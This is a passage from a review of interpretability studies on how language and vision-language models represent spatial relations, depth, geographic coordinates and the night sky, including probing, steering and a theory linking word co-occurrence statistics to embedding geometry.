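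In scenes where height was misleading, the probe's direction identified the closer object 99.0% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model answered correctly only 42.8% of the time. On photographs where height was misleading, replacing the photograph with a gray image reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the probe wasn't relying only on object types.

At the last token, by contrast, probes for which object was closer were generally near chance on the rendered scenes, while probes for the letter of the correct answer reached 91.3%. This supports the concern that differences measured at the last token mostly reflect the answer. A model could therefore have low distance coherence there and still represent depth well elsewhere.

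To test whether the model could use this representation, Zou and Marttinen added the depth direction to the patches of the object that the probe classified as closer and subtracted it from the other object's patches. In the rendered scenes with misleading height, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The gain was smaller on photographs, from 75.0% to 80.6%, and Gemma-4-12B got slightly worse on them. Some models can evidently use the depth signal when it is strong enough, but at its normal strength they often rely on height instead.

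### Does higher mean farther or nearer?

Kang and colleagues found a link between height and depth by steering LLaVA-1.5-7B with their spatial IDs, which have no depth direction. The IDs that made "above" more likely and "below" less likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely.

Perspective predicts the reverse, since higher objects in photographs are usually farther away and so should be "behind". Kang and colleagues also compared the positions of the words themselves on the grid, but their text and figure caption contradict each other. The text pairs "above" with "behind" and "below" with "front", as perspective predicts, while the caption gives the opposite pairing, which matches the steering result. The experiment therefore supports a connection between height and depth in this model, but is poor evidence that the connection comes from perspective.

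In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) found another reversed result. They asked where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then repeated the questions with a gray image. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where guessing would score 50%.

| Axis | Probe accuracy | Answers with the image | Answers with a gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
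| Left/right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above/below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| Front/back | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The model uses the image correctly for left and right. For front and back, the image makes its answers worse, so it must be using some visual information in reverse. Questions with "closer" and "farther" gave similar results, so a different interpretation of "in front" doesn't explain the reversal. Liao and colleagues report the same three patterns across 14 models.

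Above and below are the easiest relations to decode, yet removing the image doesn't change the accuracy of the model's answers. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a default preference for "above". But a constant preference can't explain the probe's 94% accuracy, because the probe needs something that differs between questions. That could be the objects' names (a lamp is usually above a rug) or visual information that the model doesn't use when answering. Amplifying the vertical direction improved the model's accuracy by 21 points with the image and 19 without it, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents information from the image.

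The reversed depth answers don't seem to be a fixed property of the model. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated the higher object as farther in 84.9% of CV-Bench-3D questions, which is exactly how often the higher object was farther. Liao and colleagues found that models with reversed answers on their task could judge other kinds of depth correctly. A single depth axis with a fixed link to height would not produce both results.

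### Position codes as the source of image axes

The vision encoder in a vision-language model attaches position codes to image patches. These codes give each patch's left–right and up–down position, as a column and row, but not its distance from the camera, so the model has to infer depth from the picture's content.

Kang and colleagues suggested that spatial IDs come from these codes. Cui and colleagues directly tested how the codes affect answers. They left the image unchanged but mirrored the column numbers, so that column w in a grid of W columns became W − 1 − w. If the model uses the codes to tell left from right, it should answer as if the image were flipped.

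| Model | Original answer matches flipped image | Answer with mirrored codes matches flipped image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

The language model has its own position numbers for the image patches, but mirroring them changed almost no left–right answers. This test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, where mirroring the numbers hardly alters the computation, but stronger in InternVL3.

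With only two possible answers, any disruption that changes a model's answer also counts as a match. Cui and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that kept the two objects in the same order still changed 17 to 44% of the answers, depending on the model. Shuffles that reversed the order changed 19 to 31 percentage points more. The order of the objects in the code therefore matters, but some of the effect is disruption. On a benchmark with four options, mirroring moved 72 to 95% of left–right answers to the opposite side, which is better evidence that the codes determine direction.

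Up–down answers depended less consistently on the row codes. Among questions the models answered correctly for both the original and the vertically flipped image, mirroring the row codes changed 51 to 70% of answers on CV-Bench and 78 to 84% on the four-option benchmark. The four-option benchmark asks whether one object is on or under another, so a model might also answer by recognizing which object supports the other.

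Mirroring the rows also changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's depth answers on a held-out half of CV-Bench-3D, compared with 19.7% for mirroring the columns. Row mirroring changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther", but only 17.2% of those that had gone against it. We would expect this if the model uses height from the row codes to judge distance. Randomly reordering the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the results show that the shortcut depends on intact row codes, but not that mirroring reverses it. The pattern didn't recur on EmbSpatial-Bench.

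### Models that never see an image

The explanation for weak depth in vision-language models doesn't extend directly to the Llama model that Tehenan and colleagues studied, because a text-only model can't learn perspective from pixels and its position codes only describe token order. The Llama model's weak front–behind axis may instead come from the different lengths of the two phrases or from sentences that don't specify a viewpoint. Text could still link height with distance through descriptions of views, such as hills rising behind a village, but the image experiments don't test that.

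One could also calculate the entanglement index from the six probe vectors of the text-only model, with "behind" in place of "far" and "in front of" in place of "close". Each relation has its own probe, so the method wouldn't force the vectors for opposite relations to be exact negatives of each other.

Height and depth are also much easier to separate in text than in photographs. A dataset can contain equal numbers of sentences such as "The lamp is above and behind the chair" and "The lamp is above and in front of the chair", with the same objects in each. One could then steer the model towards "above" and ask which object is closer to the viewer. If the answers shifted consistently towards the chair, the model would have linked height with distance without being trained on photographs.

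## How maps and spheres can arise from text statistics

Places and stars have coordinates that don't depend on a speaker's viewpoint, so researchers can compare a model's hidden states with a known map. Several studies have recovered such maps from language models. A recent theory derives the same kind of map from how often words appear near each other in text.

### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

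The best-known result, from October 2023, is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024). Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and kept the hidden state of each name's last token. From these states they predicted latitude and longitude, using the regression to coordinates described earlier with an added penalty on large weights. Their worldwide dataset has 39,585 places. Barenholtz (2026), who later reran the analysis in *World Properties without World Models*, reports that the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on places held out from the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

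### An atlas, a globe and arbitrary axes

Latitude and longitude describe a flat atlas, which cuts the world along a line through the Pacific. A globe has no cut, but it needs three coordinates. For latitude φ and longitude θ, these are

x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes to predict these three numbers from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On held-out landmarks, the predictions were on average 535 miles from the true positions, measured straight through the Earth. jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model couldn't name their country, so the average error would probably be larger on the full set.

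As in the earlier example of a plane with turned axes, a good fit to x, y and z doesn't show that the model uses those axes. If H contains the hidden states, Y contains the coordinates and λ is the strength of the penalty, the solution to the regression is

Ŵ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY,

so if we turn the globe by a rotation R and fit YR, the weights become ŴR and the errors stay the same size. The zero meridian is also only a convention. Moving it from Greenwich to Tokyo changes x and y for every place except the poles, but the fit is exactly as good. The Earth's axis of spin is a physical fact, yet the probe gives no more support to that axis than to one tilted by 45 degrees.

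Moving the zero meridian matters more for an atlas because it also moves the cut, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Suppose the hidden states contain a perfect ring, with each place at (cos θ, sin θ). No linear function of these coordinates can reproduce the jump. If places are spread evenly around the ring, the best linear readout explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in longitude. Most real places are far from the cut, so the fit can be much better, and a linear probe can predict longitude well even if the model's map is round.

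In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this roundness in text-embedding-004, a Google model that turns a text into a single vector. They built axes by subtracting the vectors of places at opposite extremes. Projections onto these axes correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. The researchers then split the world's cities into three arcs. On the arc from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the cut, the projections ordered the cities with a Kendall's τ of 0.85, where 1 is the correct order, 0 a random one and −1 the reverse.

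This result shows that the embeddings evidently don't form a flat map cut in the Pacific. On such a map, a line from Tokyo to Manhattan runs west through Europe, and Sydney would lie beyond the Tokyo end and Los Angeles beyond the Manhattan end. The order of the cities on each side of the ocean would then be reversed, and τ could be no higher than about 0. However, ordering cities along one arc doesn't establish that the embeddings form a full circle.

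### A map of the night sky

The night sky is a better test of curvature because stars and constellations lie in every direction around us. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.3, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral Large 2 and GLM-4.5-Air.

They used 188 objects, made up of the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about the object's neighbors, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the hidden state of the last token. They then used linear regression to predict each object's position on a sphere from the top eight principal components of these hidden states, fitting the regression only to the other objects.

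In every model except gpt-oss, the best layers had an R² of 65 to 85% and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions are usually in the right part of the sky. Leaving out one object is a lenient test, because nearby objects such as Orion and Rigel stay in the data when Betelgeuse is left out. But with only eight inputs, the regression can't memorize 188 positions, so the objects must be arranged in the models roughly as they are in the sky.

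Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the hidden states form a flat star chart. Such a chart uses declination and right ascension, the sky's versions of latitude and longitude. Right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to 0, so two neighboring stars can be at opposite edges of the chart. They modeled the squared distances between hidden states as a weighted sum of squared differences in each coordinate:

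‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² ≈ Σ β_c (cᵢ − cⱼ)²,

where c runs over the three coordinates of the sphere and the two of the chart. The weight for right ascension was zero or negative, while the sphere's coordinates had clearly positive weights. Declination is almost identical to one of the sphere's coordinates, so the method can't separate those two. The missing right ascension is enough to rule out a flat chart in the top eight components.

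The sphere depends heavily on the prompt. With sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. The sphere is also much less accurate than the models' answers. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, the models that could reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree of their true positions. These models included gpt-oss, whose hidden states had the weakest sphere.

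### Why a sphere has no vector for "east"

A sphere still has three straight axes, since x, y and z are linear functions of the hidden state, but a direction of travel, such as east, has no fixed vector. Suppose a ship is on the equator at (1, 0, 0). Sailing 90 degrees east takes it to (0, 1, 0), a step of (−1, 1, 0). Another 90 degrees east takes it to (−1, 0, 0), a step of (−1, −1, 0). Both steps go east, but they are at right angles. Adding the first step twice would put the ship at (−1, 2, 0), which is off the Earth's surface.

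Tehenan and colleagues define "right" as a vector that is the same wherever the objects are. A curved map can satisfy this only approximately, and only in a small region. Two steps east that start 10 degrees of longitude apart on the equator differ in direction by only 10 degrees, so a map of a single country could have a nearly constant "east". On a sphere, two hidden states that are exact negatives represent places on opposite sides of the Earth, not opposite directions of travel.

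### Static word vectors predict coordinates too

Commenters on jacob_drori's post suggested that even very simple models would contain a similar map, because the names of nearby places appear in similar texts. Barenholtz tested this idea on the places Gurnee and Tegmark had used. He averaged the static embeddings of the words in each place's name and fitted the same kind of probe to these averages. He also extracted hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model.

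The table gives results for 6,690 held-out places. The last two columns show the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
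| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Static embeddings explain about half of the variation in coordinates, although no network has processed the place name. Llama-2 does much better, but mostly at identifying the right country. A baseline that predicts the average position of each place's country scores 0.96 and 0.97, higher than any of the models.

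Some of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Wikipedia2Vec has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, so it separates places that share a name. On the places it covers, these vectors had an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B (0.77 and 0.81) and below Llama-2 (0.89 and 0.90). Their median error was 2,448 kilometers, compared with 758 for Llama-2, so Llama-2's map is considerably more accurate. The comparison favors the static vectors in one way, because Barenholtz selected the correct article for each place, while the transformers had to infer the place from its name.

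The signal in static embeddings comes from ordinary words. For each word, Barenholtz correlated its similarity to place names with the coordinates of those places. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were more similar to the names of eastern places, and the names of American universities were more similar to those of western places. Some words had correlations of up to 0.45 with a coordinate, even though the words themselves don't specify coordinates.

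A high R² may not require the countries to be arranged like a map. A linear regression could fit the coordinates even if each country had an arbitrary vector, as with the six relation phrases, because the held-out places have only 273 different country labels, fewer than the 300 dimensions of the static embeddings. The sky study avoids this problem by using only eight components.

Leaving out whole continents should expose such a regression, since it would have learned nothing about the missing countries. Barenholtz did this, and with every type of vector, the regression predicted the missing continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess would. But even a perfect globe would fail this test for longitude. A linear probe trained on an ideal ring, using longitudes from −20 to 180 degrees, places a point at −90 degrees, in the middle of the Americas, at about 67 degrees, an error of 157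 degrees. Llama-2's median error for the Americas was 152 degrees, and GloVe's was 142.

Latitude is a fairer test than longitude because its values don't wrap around, and a probe on a perfect globe would be off by only a few degrees. Llama-2's median latitude error was 34 degrees when Europe was left out of the probe's training data and 27 degrees when the Americas were. The direction that predicts latitude on some continents evidently doesn't predict it on others, which is evidence against this model having a single north–south axis for the whole world.

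### From word counts to waves

Barenholtz's results show that text statistics contain a rough map, but they don't explain why the map should have a regular shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in four steps.

*Count pairs of words.* Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the individual words. Their association is

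Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This value is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts. If they appear together twice that often, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

Training in the style of word2vec turns these counts into vectors. Karkada and others showed earlier that the dot product of the resulting vectors for words i and j is approximately Mᵢⱼ. We can calculate these vectors from the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled when multiplied by M, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Multiplying each eigenvector by √λ gives one coordinate for every word.

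*The argument assumes that association depends only on distance*, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August, and two pairs of cities the same distance apart should also have the same association. If the places lie on a ring, moving each one a step around leaves the matrix M unchanged. Sine and cosine waves keep their form under this shift, and they are the eigenvectors of M.

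If association falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and become the leading principal components. Position also varies smoothly from place to place, so a linear probe can approximate it well with a weighted sum of a few slow waves.

For a small example, take four towns A, B, C and D around a lake. Suppose each has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbors and 0.2 with the town across the water. After we subtract the average vector, the towns have these coordinates:

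| Town | Slow wave 1 | Slow wave 2 | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| C | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The two slow waves form a map of the lake, with each town opposite the one across the water, even though the only input was a table of associations. The fast wave bends the ring up and down into a saddle. Researchers have seen the same shape in models' vectors for the months and compared it to a Pringle.

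The slow waves have the same eigenvalue, 0.8, so PCA could return them rotated by any angle, as with a perfectly square grid. If text statistics depended only on distance, we would have no reason to expect north–south and east–west to be special directions in a model. Any preferred axes would have to come from the outline of the region or from departures from the symmetry.

For towns along a straight road, the slowest wave rises in a nearly straight line from one end to the other. If association falls exponentially with distance, by a factor of about 2.7 over half the road's length, this wave alone explains about 95% of the variation in position, according to a formula that Karkada and colleagues derive. Faster waves correct the remaining error. Karkada and colleagues also prove that, for places in D dimensions, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least about as fast as r^(−1/D),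 where r is the number of components the probe uses.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a ring and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, as predicted. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components of both kinds of vector varied slowly across the map. The evidence from the states is only qualitative. The researchers chose the parameters of the theoretical map by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it mainly separated two-token state names from the rest.

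A model may still learn the map if a few pairs of names never appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this for the months by setting every association between two months to zero. Static embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also tied to seasons, and their associations with the months are enough to reconstruct the ring. Associations with number words, which have no season, were not enough. Similarly, a model could reconstruct the map of places from their associations with words such as British spellings and the names of American universities.

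### Waves on a sphere

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a ring or line to any group of transformations that leaves the associations unchanged. For the night sky, these transformations are rotations, so the association between two stars should depend only on the angle between them.

The waves are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The harmonics of degree 1 are x, y and z. Degree 2 has five harmonics, including products such as xy, and degree 3 has seven. The theory predicts that the principal components will come in blocks of 3, 5 and 7 dimensions. The degree 1 block normally comes first if association declines smoothly with angle.

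Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the hidden states from the sky study and found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly degree 1, though one of them mainly reflected the difference between stars and constellations. Components 5 to 8 were mostly degree 2, followed by degree 3. Degree 1 is the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found, so the reanalysis keeps that sphere and adds dimensions to it. Storan and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that the representation is not a sphere. The angle between two objects explained 49% of the variation in the dot products of their hidden states, so about half of that variation depends on something else.

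They also looked for the sphere in astronomy books. Vectors from four star guides, with 131,000 tokens in total, had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the guides from 24 books by keeping those in which the associations between objects correlated with the cosine of the angle between them. That correlation largely measures the strength of degree 1, which is what they then looked for. The selection has less influence on degree 2, where the result was much closer to chance, at 0.39 compared with 0.27.

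### Can a model use a map that comes from statistics?

A model could still use a map that arises from text statistics. For example, training on text could produce a ring of months, and later layers could then learn to calculate with it. Karkada and colleagues make this point themselves, citing the circles that Engels and colleagues found, which models appear to use for questions such as which month comes five months after November.

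Such evidence is missing for the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the sphere plays in the model, and the sphere is too coarse to be the source of answers correct to within 1 degree. It may be a by-product of the prompts. After "the closest constellation to Betelgeuse is", the model is about to name a neighbor. Stars that are close together share many neighbors, so their hidden states would be similar even if no later computation used their positions.

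Changing the hidden state would test whether the model uses the sphere. One could rotate only the part that lies in the sphere's three dimensions, so that Betelgeuse moves to a southern position. If the model uses the sphere, it should then name southern constellations as neighbors and change its answer about whether the star is visible from Norway. The visibility question matters because its answer isn't the name of a neighbor. Random rotations of the same size should not have this consistent effect.

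Barenholtz suggests another kind of test, in which the text contradicts the usual associations. A researcher could give the model a story in which Paris is on the coast of Chile, then ask which ocean is nearest. A static embedding for "Paris" would still encode a location in Europe. If a probe trained on ordinary places located the fictional Paris in South America, the model must have updated the city's position from the context.

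### What carries over to "above" and "left"

The link between word counts and vectors applies to any words, including relation words. It gives a simple condition for right angles between static embeddings. If dot products equal associations, the dot product of (above − below) with (left − right) is

M(above, left) − M(above, right) − M(below, left) + M(below, right).

This is zero if "above" favors "left" over "right" exactly as much as "below" does. Ordinary text gives little reason to expect a difference, so the two axes would probably be nearly perpendicular even if the vectors contained no spatial information.

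Karkada and colleagues also extend their model to properties with two values. Each property then has its own dimension, with its two values at opposite ends. Dimensions for different properties are at right angles, and the vector for a combination of values is the sum of the vectors for each value. The model therefore reproduces the three patterns that Tehenan and colleagues looked for. However, it requires every word to have a value for every property. "Northwest" meets this requirement for north–south and east–west, but "above" doesn't meet it for left–right.

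The assumption about distance is doubtful for relation words. If "above" and "below" were distant points on a map, they should seldom appear together, yet phrases such as "above and below" and "left and right" are common. Suppose the six relation words have only two levels of association, o between opposites and p between words from different pairs. Each direction that separates a pair of opposites then has more variation than the directions that separate the three pairs only if p is greater than o. If opposites appear together more often than words from different pairs, the leading components distinguish vertical words from horizontal ones before they distinguish "above" from "below". None of these papers measured o and p.

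The theory also can't explain how the hidden states that Tehenan and colleagues used come to encode a position. The word "table" has the same static embedding whether the cup is above it or below it, so attention has to bring in the relation from the rest of the sentence. Word counts might explain the directions that "above" and "below" contribute, but not how the model would compute where a particular cup is.
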